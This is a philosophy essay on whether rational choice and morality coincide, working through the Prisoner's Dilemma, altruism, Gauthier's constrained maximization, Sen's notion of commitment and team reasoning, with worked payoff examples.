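# Can Rationality and Morality Coincide? Group Identity, Shared Reasons and the Community of All Humanity

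## Why can the rational choice differ from the moral one?

Rationality and morality are two standards for judging what someone does. A person acts rationally when her choice serves her aims, given what she believes, and morally when she does what she owes to others. The two usually agree. For example, honest traders tend to keep their customers. But in *Moral Rationalism Without Overridingness*, Archer describes a man who finds a lost child on his way to an important job interview. It seems that he morally ought to help her find her parents, but he also has a strong self-interested reason to walk on. Philosophers disagree about what he has most reason to do, all things considered, and about whether that question has an answer.

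### Preference, benefit and expected utility

The theory of rational choice that economists and many philosophers use begins with preferences. A person prefers one outcome to another when she ranks it higher, all things considered. Schinner (2024), in *The Rationality of Team Reasoning*, sets out the theory's two requirements. First, the person's preferences must be consistent. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, for example, she must prefer tea to water, and a few further axioms set similar conditions. Second, she must choose the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how highly she ranks an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An option with an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so she should choose it over a certain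 utility of 4.

An observer can use the theory to judge other people's choices, and a person can use it to make her own. The second use matters more here, because a person who asks "why should I do what morality requires?" is asking about her own choice.

Nothing so far implies that a rational person is selfish, because people can prefer things that don't benefit them. A woman who spends her holiday savings on a stranger's operation, and tells nobody, may get exactly what she most prefers while ending up with less money and no holiday. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2001) points out in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of ‘preference’* that economists often use preference to explain how people behave, to define how well off they are, and to say which acts are rational. Combining these uses rules out sacrifice by definition, because whatever the woman chooses must be what she prefers, and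 satisfying her preferences must be good for her. Preference and benefit therefore need to be kept separate. The numbers in the game below measure preference, whether or not what a person prefers benefits her.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two farmers share an irrigation ditch. They have promised each other to spend Saturday clearing it, each at her own end and out of the other's sight. Each can keep the promise (cooperate) or stay at home (defect). They will face this choice only once, and nobody can enforce the promise. The first number in each cell is the first farmer's utility and the second is her neighbour's.

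| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First farmer cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **First farmer defects** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If her neighbour works, the first farmer gets 4 by working and 5 by staying at home. If her neighbour stays at home, she gets 0 by working and 3 by staying at home. Staying at home is better for her either way, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates working. She does not need to guess what her neighbour will do, or even know what her neighbour wants.

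Defecting also has the higher expected utility. Suppose she thinks that her neighbour will cooperate with probability *q*, and that her own choice makes no difference to *q*. Cooperating is then worth 4*q* to her, and defecting is worth 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*), which is 3 + 2*q*. Defecting is therefore better by 3 − 2*q*. This difference is 3 if she is sure her neighbour will defect and 1 if she is sure her neighbour will cooperate, so trust alone does not make cooperating the rational choice.

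The neighbour can reason in the same way, so both stay at home and get 3, when both could have had 4. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other available outcome would be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. Both staying at home is the only one of the four outcomes that fails this test. The outcomes in which only one farmer stays at home pass, because any change would leave that farmer worse off. Pareto efficiency therefore counts against both farmers staying at home, but not against one exploiting the other. Anyone who thinks that exploitation is wrong needs a further principle, such as fairness or the duty to keep a promise.

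With these payoffs, a farmer who works while her neighbour stays at home lowers the total from 6 to 5, because she gives up 3 and adds only 2 to her neighbour's payoff. The total rises to 8 only when both work. In some versions of the game, every act of cooperation raises the total, so even a lone cooperator does some net good. Since that is not true here, the case for cooperating has to rest on what the two can do together.

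In 1950, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested a game with this structure at the Rand Corporation. It is called the Prisoner's Dilemma after a story Albert Tucker later attached to it, in which a prosecutor tempts two suspects to confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the experiment, pointed out that cooperation over many rounds does not show that defecting would be irrational in a single one. In a repeated game, players can reward or punish each other's earlier choices, so cooperating may be in a player's own interest. A single round lacks that incentive, which makes it harder to reconcile rationality with morality there.

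The game has the same result even when the players aren't greedy. Suppose the farmers are replaced by two parents, each of whom cares only about her own child, and the numbers measure how well each child does. Neither parent is thinking of herself, yet they still end up with 3 when they could have had 4. According to the encyclopedia, people who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or otherwise, may all achieve less of them than if they had not pursued them rationally.

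### Many people and a shared resource

Larger groups can face the same problem. In a 1968 article in *Science*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders who graze cattle on an open pasture. In an example with invented numbers, a hundred herders each decide whether to add one more cow. Each extra cow brings its owner 10 but does 50 worth of damage to the grass. The herders share that damage equally, so each loses 0.5. Whatever the others do, a herder gains 9.5 by adding her cow. But if all hundred add one, each gains 10 and loses 50, leaving everyone 40 worse off than if no one had.

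Voting has a similar structure, and Schinner takes it from Anderson as the standard example of a public good that no single contribution noticeably affects. A candidate's supporter has to give up an hour to vote, and her vote will almost certainly not decide the result. The structure is not quite the same, because she does better by voting if the candidate is exactly one vote short, so staying at home does not strictly dominate. But she can hardly ever know that this is the case, and her vote makes no difference if too few of her side turn out or if enough do without her.

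The number of people involved also changes the moral situation, although the incentives stay much the same. The farmer who stays at home lets down one person, who will notice, whereas the herder who adds a cow leaves each of the others half a unit worse off, which they may never detect, and it becomes harder to say whom she has wronged. More restraint is not always better, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if cooperating meant keeping all cattle off the grass, universal cooperation would keep the pasture in perfect condition but feed nobody.

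Many philosophers feel that this must count against the standard theory. Rationality is supposed to help people get what they want, yet here two rational people predictably get less of it than two irrational ones. The philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid, whom Schinner quotes, finds it "counterintuitive to say that it is rational to be inefficient." A defender of the theory can reply that each farmer controls only her own Saturday, so neither can choose that both of them work. Whatever the other does, each does better by staying at home. She therefore gets the best result within her own power, which is what the theory is meant to secure. I think this reply is strong as long as the person choosing is a single farmer with a single farmer's options.

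### Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason

The Prisoner's Dilemma does not cover every conflict between reason and duty. Each farmer would rather they both worked than neither did, so each can gain from a general habit of keeping promises. But the man who meets the lost child may gain nothing by helping her. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) stated the conflict in a form that includes the man's case.

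Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874) compares three "methods", or ways of reasoning about what one ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) lists them as egoism, which aims at one's own greatest happiness; intuitional morality, which follows rules such as truth-telling and promise-keeping; and utilitarianism, which aims at everyone's happiness. Sidgwick came to think that everyday moral rules rest on principles that support utilitarianism, which left egoism and utilitarianism as the two competing methods.

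In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick found both egoism and utilitarianism reasonable. It seemed to him as certain as an axiom of arithmetic that he should treat others as he ought to be treated in their place, and should promote the general happiness. But he also held that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental". Each person is concerned with the quality of her own life in a way that she is not concerned with anyone else's, and he could see no proof that this difference should not determine her ultimate aim. If an egoist says that her happiness is good as part of the good of the universe, a utilitarian can reply that other people's happiness is part of that good too. No argument of this kind works against an egoist who says only that her happiness is the rational end *for her*.

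The remaining hope was to show her that doing her duty was always in her own interest. Sidgwick thought that in a tolerable society it generally is, because of the law, other people's opinion and one's own conscience. But experience could not prove that it always is, and the more closely he looked at these rewards and penalties, the less likely it seemed. Utilitarian duty is even harder to reconcile with self-interest, because it asks for larger sacrifices than ordinary morality, and when it requires breaking an accepted rule, the public disapproves of the person who does her duty.

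A just God could close the gap by rewarding duty and punishing its neglect. Sidgwick wanted this to be true, but he looked for assurance of it in his own moral convictions and found none. He concluded that without such assurance, people need not give up morality, but they would have to give up the idea of making it completely rational. When duty and self-interest really conflict, practical reason is "divided against itself", and people will act on whichever non-rational impulses are stronger. Sidgwick ended the first edition in despair, writing that "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos", as *The sanctions of utilitarianism* recounts. In the later text, he instead ends by asking whether reason's need for consistency is itself a ground for believing that duty and interest agree, much as people accept some assumptions about nature because they cannot do without them.

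Sidgwick's egoism differs from expected utility theory, which leaves people free to prefer what they like. Under that theory, someone who cares above all about the general happiness can rationally pursue it. For Sidgwick, she would still have a reason to look after her own happiness, whatever she preferred. Changing people's preferences might therefore remove many practical conflicts without solving his problem. That problem rests on the idea that each person properly deliberates as one separate individual among others, and the defence of the farmer who stays at home rests on much the same idea.

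### Three things "coincide" may mean

The claim that rationality and morality coincide could mean that reason always *permits* the moral act. A person who does her duty would then never be irrational, though doing something else might sometimes be equally rational. The claim could also mean, more strongly, that reason always *requires* the moral act, so that wrongdoing is always irrational. Dorsey (2012), in *Against the Supremacy of Morality*, calls these two versions Permission and Supremacy. He distinguishes both from the much weaker idea that there is always some reason to do what morality requires, though other reasons might always outweigh it.

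Dorsey thinks the stronger claim is probably false. In one of his cases, a student named Andrea can either live at home and support her parents, who are grieving for her younger sibling, or go to a distant college because it matters to her. She would lose little by staying. Dorsey finds it plausible that she morally ought to stay but is rationally justified in leaving. One could object that morality takes her own interests into account and leaves her free to go. Dorsey replies that we can be confident she is rationally justified before we have settled the moral question, which should not be possible if her rational justification depended on the moral answer. How persuasive this is depends on whether one shares his confidence. Even if he is right, the case does not refute the modest claim, because nothing in it suggests that Andrea would be irrational to stay. In *Moral Reasons and the Moral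 Problem*, Gert (2024) defends this middle position, that moral acts are always rationally permissible but only sometimes rationally required.

The best argument for the stronger claim appeals to blame. Archer notes that it would be odd to blame the man for leaving the child while granting that he did what he had most reason to do. But Archer also shows that the claim has two possible explanations. Moral reasons might always outweigh other reasons, or an act might be morally required only if the person already has most reason to do it. Archer thinks the argument supports the second explanation. On that view, the agreement between reason and morality limits what morality can demand, and an egoist could accept it by concluding that morality demands very little.

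The most ambitious claim is that moral principles are principles of rational choice. David Gauthier makes this claim in a Tanner Lecture, where he contrasts himself with John Rawls. Rawls used principles of rational choice as tools for building a theory of justice, while Gauthier treats moral theory as part of the theory of rational choice and holds that people use moral principles to solve certain problems of choice. His claim goes beyond agreement about which acts to choose. If Sidgwick's God rewarded every dutiful act, self-interest would always require what duty requires, but the egoist's principle and the moral principle would still be different principles. Even if Gauthier is right, the rational choice may not always be the moral one. If morality supplies only some of the principles of rational choice, the others may conflict with it, and we would need a way to decide which takes priority.

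On the standard theory, even the modest claim is false in the farmers' case. Defecting is the dominant strategy, so a farmer who keeps her promise makes a mistake. An argument that rationality and morality coincide must first show that keeping the promise is not a mistake before it can establish anything stronger. The later sections examine which of the three claims each argument establishes.

Anderson argues that what people have reason to do depends on who they take themselves to be. If the farmer sees herself as a separate individual, she has reason to maximize her own utility and stay at home. If she sees herself and her neighbour as "we", she has reason to do her part in what is best for them to do together. Anderson holds that if people come to identify with a "we" that includes all of humanity, the principles on which it is rational for them to act will be the principles of morality.

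## Can altruism, bargaining or commitment remove the conflict?

The farmer may not need to think of herself and her neighbour as "we" to have a reason to keep her promise. She might care about her neighbour, or value working together for its own sake. She might do better in life as someone who keeps her agreements, or she might be able to set her own goals aside. If any of these is enough, a person choosing as a separate individual can keep the promise without making a mistake, and Anderson's appeal to identity is unnecessary.

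### Altruism

The numbers in the farmers' game stood for preferences. To see what altruism would change, suppose instead that they measure how much each farmer benefits, and that both farmers are altruists who want the total benefit to be as large as possible. They now rank the outcomes by the same totals:

| | Neighbour works | Neighbour stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **First farmer works** | 8 | 5 |
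| **First farmer stays at home** | 5 | 6 |

An altruist who expects her neighbour to work should work too, because 8 is better than 5. But if she expects her neighbour to stay at home, she should also stay at home, because 6 is better than 5. Two altruists can therefore leave the ditch blocked, even though each correctly expects the other to stay at home and does the most good she can given that.

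Altruism still makes a difference, because the altruist's best choice now depends on how much she trusts her neighbour, whereas in the original game staying at home was always better. If she thinks that her neighbour will work with probability *q*, working is worth 8*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 3*q*, and staying at home is worth 5*q* + 6(1 − *q*) = 6 − *q*. Working is therefore better whenever *q* is above 1/4.

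Most people care about their neighbours less than they care about themselves. Suppose the farmer counts each unit of her neighbour's benefit as worth *w* units of her own. If her neighbour works, working is worth 4 + 4*w* to her and staying at home is worth 5, so she should work if *w* is above 1/4. If her neighbour stays at home, working is worth 5*w* and staying at home is worth 3 + 3*w*, so she should work only if *w* is above 1.5. A modest concern for her neighbour is therefore enough to make her work when her neighbour does, but she would have to care about her neighbour more than one and a half times as much as about herself to have reason to work alone.

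Altruism works better with other payoffs. If each farmer got 2 instead of 3 when both stayed at home, a lone worker would raise the total from 4 to 5, and an altruist should work whatever she expected the other farmer to do. Likewise, an altruist among Hardin's herders would never add a cow, because an extra cow does the group more harm than good. The difficulty remains when a contribution does good only if enough other people contribute too.

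Even where altruism works, it covers only part of morality. The total is 5 whichever farmer exploits the other, and their having made a promise adds nothing to it. The standard theory also does not require anyone to be an altruist, so an egoist who does not care about the total makes no mistake.

### Voting and small chances

Anderson argues that altruism also fails to explain why people should contribute to large public goods. A woman who wants a candidate to win for everyone's sake has the same problem as one who only wants a tax cut for herself. Her vote is so unlikely to decide the result that it will almost certainly benefit nobody. If she wants to help people, it seems she should skip voting and spend the hour with a sick friend.

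But a very small chance of a very large benefit can be worth a great deal. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this point about voting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) applies similar reasoning to other acts that seem too small to matter. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate's victory would be worth $100 to each of 100 million people. The victory is worth $10 billion, so her vote has an expected value of $1,000 to an altruist. An egoist, who counts only her own $100, should value the same vote at a thousandth of a cent.

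With so much at stake, an altruist who could otherwise do $20 worth of good in the hour should vote if her chance of deciding the election is better than 1 in 500 million. The argument works for small electorates too. In a town of 10,000 people who would each gain $100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the election also makes a vote worth $1,000.

This shows that altruists sometimes have enough reason to vote, but not that they always do. In a safe seat, the chance of a tie may be too small to justify voting, even with $10 billion at stake. The voter may also be wrong about the candidates. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that her candidate would be better by $100 a head and a 40% chance that the other would be better by the same amount, the expected value of her vote falls from $1,000 to $200.

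The argument doesn't help the farmers much either. An altruistic farmer who thinks there is less than a 1 in 4 chance that her neighbour will work has already taken that chance into account, and the expected total is still higher if she stays at home.

Anderson's claim therefore has to be narrower. Altruism gives people reason to contribute when the expected benefit to others outweighs what they give up, as it does in many elections. But some people think they should vote even in a safe seat, because otherwise they would be leaving the work to everyone else. Concern for good results alone cannot justify that belief.

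### Valuing cooperation for its own sake

Perhaps these people value taking part for its own sake. If working with others gave the farmer an extra 4 regardless of the outcome, she would get 8 or 4 by working and only 5 or 3 by staying at home, so working would be her dominant strategy.

Anderson tests this idea by imagining that officials burn the ballots without counting them. People who valued voting for its own sake would still have as much reason to go to the polls. But most voters would see no point in going if they knew about the plan, and would be angry if they found out afterwards. They vote to help elect someone, so an explanation that leaves out this purpose misdescribes their reason.

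The thought experiment doesn't rule out that a voter values taking part in a joint effort only when the effort can achieve something. Similarly, the farmer might get an extra 2 from working only if her neighbour works too. She would then get 6 by working and 5 by staying at home if her neighbour works, but 0 and 3 if her neighbour doesn't, so she should work if she is more than 75% sure that her neighbour will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player does best by cooperating if she is sure that the other will. Davis (2004), in *Identity and Commitment*, notes that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen was interested in how a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma could become an assurance game.

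An assurance game is easier to solve than a Prisoner's Dilemma, but two farmers who don't trust each other will still stay at home. The extra 2 also needs explaining. If the farmer values working with her neighbour because she thinks she ought to do her part, the number reflects the effect of her reason but doesn't explain why it is a good one. Sen makes a similar point about Japanese employees who work themselves to death, in a remark quoted by Schmid in *Beyond Self-Goal Choice* (2009). He accepts that economists can describe them "as if" they preferred to do this, but thinks that explaining what is really going on takes more than a formal equivalent.

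### Gauthier's constrained maximization

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tries to show that an individual has reason to cooperate even if she cares about nobody else and takes no pleasure in cooperating. He asks which disposition, or settled way of choosing, would serve her best. A *straightforward maximizer* always takes the option with the highest expected utility for herself. A *constrained maximizer* keeps to fair and mutually beneficial arrangements with people she expects to do the same, even when she could gain by cheating them. She behaves like a straightforward maximizer with everyone else, to avoid being exploited where she can.

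People prefer to make agreements with those who will keep them. A constrained maximizer therefore gets opportunities that others will deny to a known cheat, and these may be worth more than the gains from cheating. Gauthier concludes that a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximizer. He adds that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. If he is right, the farmer who keeps her promise to a trustworthy neighbour is acting rationally, although she would gain more that day by staying at home.

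Gauthier's argument depends on how well people can judge one another's dispositions. If everyone's disposition were obvious, constrained maximizers would cooperate among themselves and get 4, while straightforward maximizers would get 3. If nobody could tell the difference, straightforward maximizers could exploit constrained ones. He assumes that real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing.

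His calculation can be applied to the farmers' payoffs. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognize each other with probability *m* and get 4 each, and otherwise they both defect and get 3. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, there is a probability *e* that she trusts the wrong person. She then gets 0 and the cheat gets 5, and otherwise both get 3. The expected utilities are:

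- constrained maximizer: 3 + *rm* − 3(1 − *r*)*e*
- straightforward maximizer: 3 + 2*re*

A constrained maximizer expects to do better than a straightforward one if *m*/*e*, the ratio of the probability of successful recognition to that of exploitation, is greater than 3/*r* − 1, where *r* is the constrained share of the population. The ratio must be above 5 if half the population is constrained, and above 29 if only a tenth is. When half are constrained, *m* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.1, a constrained maximizer expects 3.25 and a straightforward one 3.1. If *e* rises to 0.2, the constrained maximizer expects 3.1 and the straightforward one 3.2. Gauthier's conclusion therefore holds best where trustworthy people are already common, and someone who lives among cheats may have no reason to become trustworthy.

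Many critics accept that constraint can benefit the agent but deny that this makes each constrained act rational. Parfit imagines a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats will not work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but his acts under its influence are not. Similarly, once the farmer has won her neighbour's trust, she would still gain 1 on Saturday by staying at home. Gauthier can answer that someone who reopens the question on Saturday never had the disposition, and might not have won that trust. This explains why she needed to be a constrained maximizer, but it makes the act itself rational only if we should judge acts by the dispositions behind them, which the standard theory does not do.

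A more serious moral problem concerns people with nothing to offer. Constrained maximizers restrain themselves only in arrangements that benefit them. If someone can neither contribute to an arrangement nor do damage by staying out of it, mutual benefit gives them no reason to include her. Gauthier accepts that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality of mutual benefit. He adds a rule against improving one's own position by making others worse off, but it is rational to accept that rule only because it prepares the way for cooperation, so it gives no protection to people with whom no one expects to cooperate. Others may look after the people the agreement leaves out, but that protection depends on affection or pity. Gauthier's argument gives the man who meets the lost child on his way to an interview no reason to stop, since he may never see her or her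 parents again.

### Can prudence alone select a moral principle?

Gauthier belongs to a tradition that tries to derive moral principles from what self-interested people would agree to. So does Michael Moehler, but his *Minimal Morality* (2018) has a more limited aim. Moehler considers people who share no moral ideals and are ready to fight over their conflicting interests. He argues that if they are prudent and strongly prefer peace, they will settle on a single principle, which gives everyone a minimum standard of living, if the disputed goods allow it, and divides the rest according to bargaining power.

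Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, test this argument with a formal model in which two people must repeatedly divide resources and fight if they follow different principles. Moehler considers only his own principle and the two that give everything to one person or the other. Messina and Wiens grant that reasonable people would probably settle on his among these three, but they see no reason to exclude other principles, such as a fixed division.

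Suppose, to put invented numbers into their model, that there are 10 units to divide and that fighting would waste 3, leaving Rowan with 6 and Collins with 1. Both do better than fighting under any peaceful division that gives Rowan more than 6 and Collins more than 1. If each expects the other to insist on seven to three, neither can gain by insisting on something else. The same is true of eight to two and every other division in that range, so prudence permits infinitely many principles. Rowan may prefer eight to two, but it isn't rational to hold out for it when Collins won't accept it.

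The guaranteed minimum is harder still to justify. Ordinary bargaining, on the standard model that Moehler starts from, would split the 3 units saved by peace equally, so Rowan would get 7.5 and Collins 2.5. If Collins needs only 2 to live on, she has enough without the guarantee, and Rowan has no reason to give her more. If she needs 3, Moehler's principle would first add 2 to her starting position, and the final division would be 5.5 for Rowan and 4.5 for Collins. Rowan would get 6 by fighting, so he would rather fight. Messina and Wiens prove that, in their model, the guarantee makes the stronger person prefer fighting whenever ordinary bargaining would leave the weaker person below the minimum.

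Moehler could reply that a well-fed Collins would produce more, leaving both with more to divide in later years. Messina and Wiens answer that this adds an assumption, and that a larger or smaller concession might increase production just as much. Their proofs do not refute Gauthier, who uses a different bargaining principle and a different conception of rationality. But both Gauthier's theory and Moehler's make a person's moral claims depend on what she can offer or threaten, so Collins would be in an even worse position if she were too weak to fight at all.

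If Gauthier is right about dispositions, he shows that keeping a promise need not be a mistake. But self-interest may support too many principles to give clear guidance, and those principles don't protect some of the people who most need protection.

### Sen on sympathy and commitment

Altruism and constrained maximization both still aim in some way to satisfy the individual's preferences. Sen questions that aim in "Rational Fools" (1977), objecting, as Anderson later did, that economists use one preference ordering to represent several different things, including a person's welfare and her choices. He writes that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces.

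Sen distinguishes two kinds of concern for others, sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, because other people's suffering affects your own welfare. If hearing about it doesn't make you suffer, but you think it is wrong and act to stop it, you act from commitment. Sen calls action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, since other people's pleasure and pain become your own, so helping them may help you.

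Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that sympathy need not lead to action, because you can be glad that a friend has recovered without having helped. And when sympathy does lead you to help, your goal need not be your own relief. Peacock also thinks that commitment differs from sympathy in the reason for the choice, not in its effect on the person's welfare. On this reading, a woman who campaigns against torture because it is wrong acts from commitment even if she feels better afterwards. Pauer-Studer (2006), in *Identity, Commitment, and Morality*, instead takes a committed act to be one that does not increase the person's welfare. Peacock's reading seems better, because on Pauer-Studer's an act could stop being a commitment just because it made the person happy.

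According to Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation*, Sen's examples of commitment include voting, telling the truth, contributing to public goods and working hard when nobody is checking. In these cases, self-interest gives people a reason to leave the effort to others. Commitment can therefore lead people to cooperate where self-interest would not. The next question is whether commitment can be rational.

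In later work, Sen distinguishes three assumptions that economists tend to run together. Davis sets them out:

- *Self-centred welfare*: a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and the other features of her own life.
- *Self-welfare goal*: her only goal is to maximize her own welfare.
- *Self-goal choice*: she bases her choices entirely on the pursuit of her own goals.

A person who feels sympathy violates only self-centred welfare. Someone who works for social justice even though it makes her worse off violates the self-welfare goal too, but she may still be pursuing a goal of her own. Expected utility theory can accommodate both, because people can prefer things that do not benefit them. Sen claims, more controversially, that a committed person can also violate self-goal choice. In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) says people can follow rules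 that take them beyond pursuing their own goals, even unselfish ones.

He can say this because he thinks reason requires more than efficiently pursuing whatever a person happens to want. Pauer-Studer discusses the example of a man who wants to cut off his toes. A sharp knife would be a better means than a blunt one, but choosing it would hardly make him rational. Sen thinks that a rational person can also examine her goals and ask what she should want. If so, it may be rational for her to put a goal aside because of what pursuing it would do to others.

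### Can a person act on goals that are not her own?

The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose argument Pauer-Studer reports, divides Sen's commitments into two kinds. Someone with a *goal-modifying* commitment changes her goals in response to other people. Pettit has no objection to this, because she then pursues her new goals in the ordinary way. Someone with a *goal-displacing* commitment acts on other people's goals without making them her own. Pettit finds this "highly implausible". We normally explain what a person does by saying what she wanted and how she thought she could get it. If the farmer clears the ditch, she must have had some goal in doing so, and it is hard to see how that goal could not be hers.

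Schmid develops the objection using the idea of intention. If I intend to close the door, I succeed only if I close it. If you close it first, or the wind does, I may be glad it is shut, but I haven't done what I intended. I can try to get you to close it, but I cannot intend your action the way I intend mine. So when I act for your sake, I still have to make your goal my own. Identifying completely with you would not help, because I would only be pursuing my own goal of being like you. Schmid raises these points to answer them, but they do rule out the idea that a committed person simply acts from someone else's point of view.

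Pauer-Studer defends Sen by arguing that when we adopt another person's goal, we endorse its content and so make it our own. Suppose I enjoy being lazy and eating sweets, but after thinking about my health I take up my friend's goal of jogging every day. That goal is now mine too. We may also give up a goal because it would burden other people too much. In her view, such changes leave intact a person's more basic identity as someone who can reflect on what she does, so Sen's idea threatens neither identity nor the usual explanation of action.

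This makes commitment intelligible, but only by giving up the claim that Pettit attacked. Pauer-Studer accepts that a person who endorses a new goal is still pursuing a goal of her own. The jogger also has a self-interested reason for the change, which makes her a poor example of commitment. In the farmers' game, if the farmer adds her neighbour's goal to her own and gives both equal weight, she becomes the altruist who stays at home when she expects her neighbour to. If she replaces her own goal with her neighbour's, she should work regardless of what her neighbour does, since her work gives her neighbour 4 instead of 0, or 5 instead of 3. But she would then work even for a neighbour who exploits her, which the promise did not require.

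Part of the dispute is about the word "goal". If it means whatever a person is trying to do when she acts, self-goal choice is true of every action and cannot distinguish rational actions from irrational ones. If it means an outcome that she wants to bring about, the assumption is open to question. Schmid says in a note that people can pursue others' goals in this second sense without difficulty. Cudd describes an example of Sen's that fits this sense. Someone who prefers mangoes to apples takes an apple because only one mango is left and others have still to choose. She still prefers mangoes, but she follows a rule about how to pursue that preference.

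A defender of expected utility can answer that taking the last mango is a different outcome from taking one of several, and that the chooser ranks it lower than taking an apple. Outcomes can always be redescribed in this way, but the chooser ranks this one low because she accepts the rule, so the ranking cannot be her reason for accepting it. The farmer might likewise keep her promise because she accepts a rule, while still wishing that she could spend Saturday at home.

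Cudd defends goal-displacing commitments in another way. She thinks they face a dilemma: if the motive comes from outside the person, the act isn't really hers, and if it comes from inside, it hasn't displaced her goals. She answers that some commitments are tacit, meaning that people follow them without being aware of them. This may well explain much everyday honesty. It is less help to a farmer who has begun to ask whether she should keep her promise, because she is now aware of the commitment and needs to know whether to act on it.

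Cudd notes that Sen counts loyalty to a class, a community or an occupational group as commitment, and that people can make sacrifices for a bad cause. A gang member who goes to prison to protect the others has set his own interests aside, just as the honest farmer has. If Sen is right, neither of them is irrational merely for acting against self-interest. This removes one obstacle to the modest claim that reason always permits the moral act, but it gives us no way to tell which commitments reason supports.

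Schmid's own defence of Sen points towards a different kind of goal, one that people share. When two people play a duet, each plays her part as a contribution to something they are doing together, so we cannot fully describe her individual goal without mentioning the shared one. Schmid adds that a person can fall short of a shared goal. A passer-by helping to push a car may suddenly lose the will to push, while still thinking of moving the car as "our" goal. In his view, the shared goal gives her a reason to do her part that does not depend on what she wants as an individual. The group's members still do all the acting, and the team is not an additional person.

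This is the most convincing way to make sense of Sen's claim, but it no longer treats the chooser as a separate individual. Pauer-Studer reports that Anderson agrees that commitment can lead people out of a Prisoner's Dilemma but complains that Sen offers no alternative principle of rational choice to explain how. A farmer who stops maximizing her own expected utility needs another way to decide when she should work and when she may stay at home. Anderson suggests that she look for it in what she and her neighbour have reason to do together.

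## How can asking "What should we do?" make cooperation rational?

If the two farmers already think of themselves as "we" (leaving aside for now whether they have good reason to), each can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what my neighbour will probably do?" She considers all the combinations of actions open to the two of them, picks the best one, and does her part in it. David Hodgson proposed this way of reasoning, called team reasoning, in 1967, and the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden later built it into game theory. They kept the standard idea that a rational agent chooses the best means to its ends, but allowed a group to be the agent.

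### From "I" to "we"

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, write the reasoning out as an argument that any member of a group can go through alone:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. Each member identifies with the group.
3. Each member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. One plan, and only one, makes that payoff highest.
5. So I should do my part in that plan.

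Premises 2 to 4 must be common knowledge, meaning that every member knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Gold and Sugden use "identifies" to mean that a member thinks of the group as a single agent with a single objective. In a group of one, the argument becomes ordinary individual reasoning, so the standard theory is a special case.

The argument for staying at home is valid too, but it starts from the premise that *I* am the agent, while team reasoning starts from the premise that *we* are. Gold and Sugden conclude that the two arguments don't contradict each other, because nobody can consistently accept both sets of premises at once.

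To use the argument, the farmers need a payoff for the group. The simplest choice is the average of their two utilities:

| | Neighbour works | Neighbour stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **First farmer works** | 4 | 2.5 |
| **First farmer stays at home** | 2.5 | 3 |

These numbers are half the totals that the altruistic farmers cared about, so changing the payoffs alone does not solve the altruists' problem. Both farmers working and both staying at home are Nash equilibria, because in either case neither farmer can improve the result by changing only her own choice. A farmer who chooses separately still has to guess which of the two to expect.

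The farmers no longer have to guess what each other will do once the agent changes as well. If the two farmers are one agent, that agent has four options, worth 4, 2.5, 2.5 and 3, and should take the one worth 4. Each farmer then works because working is her part of that option. She doesn't first estimate the chance that her neighbour will work, just as a pianist doesn't estimate the chance that her left hand will join in before she plays with her right.

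### The Hi-Lo game

The averaged game is a version of what Bacharach named the Hi-Lo game. In his example, quoted in *What Is Team Reasoning?*, you and another person each click on A or B. You get £100 each if you both click on A, £1 each if you both click on B, and nothing if you click on different letters.

It seems obvious that you should both click on A. Gold and Colman (2018) report in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that virtually all players in experiments choose the better option. But it is surprisingly hard to say why they are right. On the standard theory, each of you should click on A only if you think the other is likely enough to do so. If each of you were sure that the other would click on B, you would both be right to click on B.

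Clicking on A has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the other person clicks on A is above 1 in 101. Hardly anyone would doubt that it is, but assuming that you are both rational gives you no reason to believe even that.

Gold and Colman reject the assumption that, for lack of evidence, the other person is equally likely to click on either letter. On that assumption, clicking on A would be worth £50 to you and clicking on B 50p, so you would click on A. But she could reason in the same way and would then be certain to click on A, which contradicts the even chances you started from. Some psychological theories assume that people think only a step or two ahead. These theories predict that players will click on A, but they describe people who reason imperfectly, so they don't explain why perfect reasoners should do it. Altruism doesn't explain it either, because you and the other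 person always receive equal amounts, and the payoffs therefore stay the same however much weight you give to hers.

Team reasoning solves the problem easily. Of the four possible combinations of choices, both clicking on A is best for both of you, so you should do your part by clicking on A. The farmers' averaged game has the same structure. Subtracting 2.5 from every number in the table changes nobody's choice, and the payoffs become 1.5 if both work, 0.5 if both stay at home and 0 otherwise.

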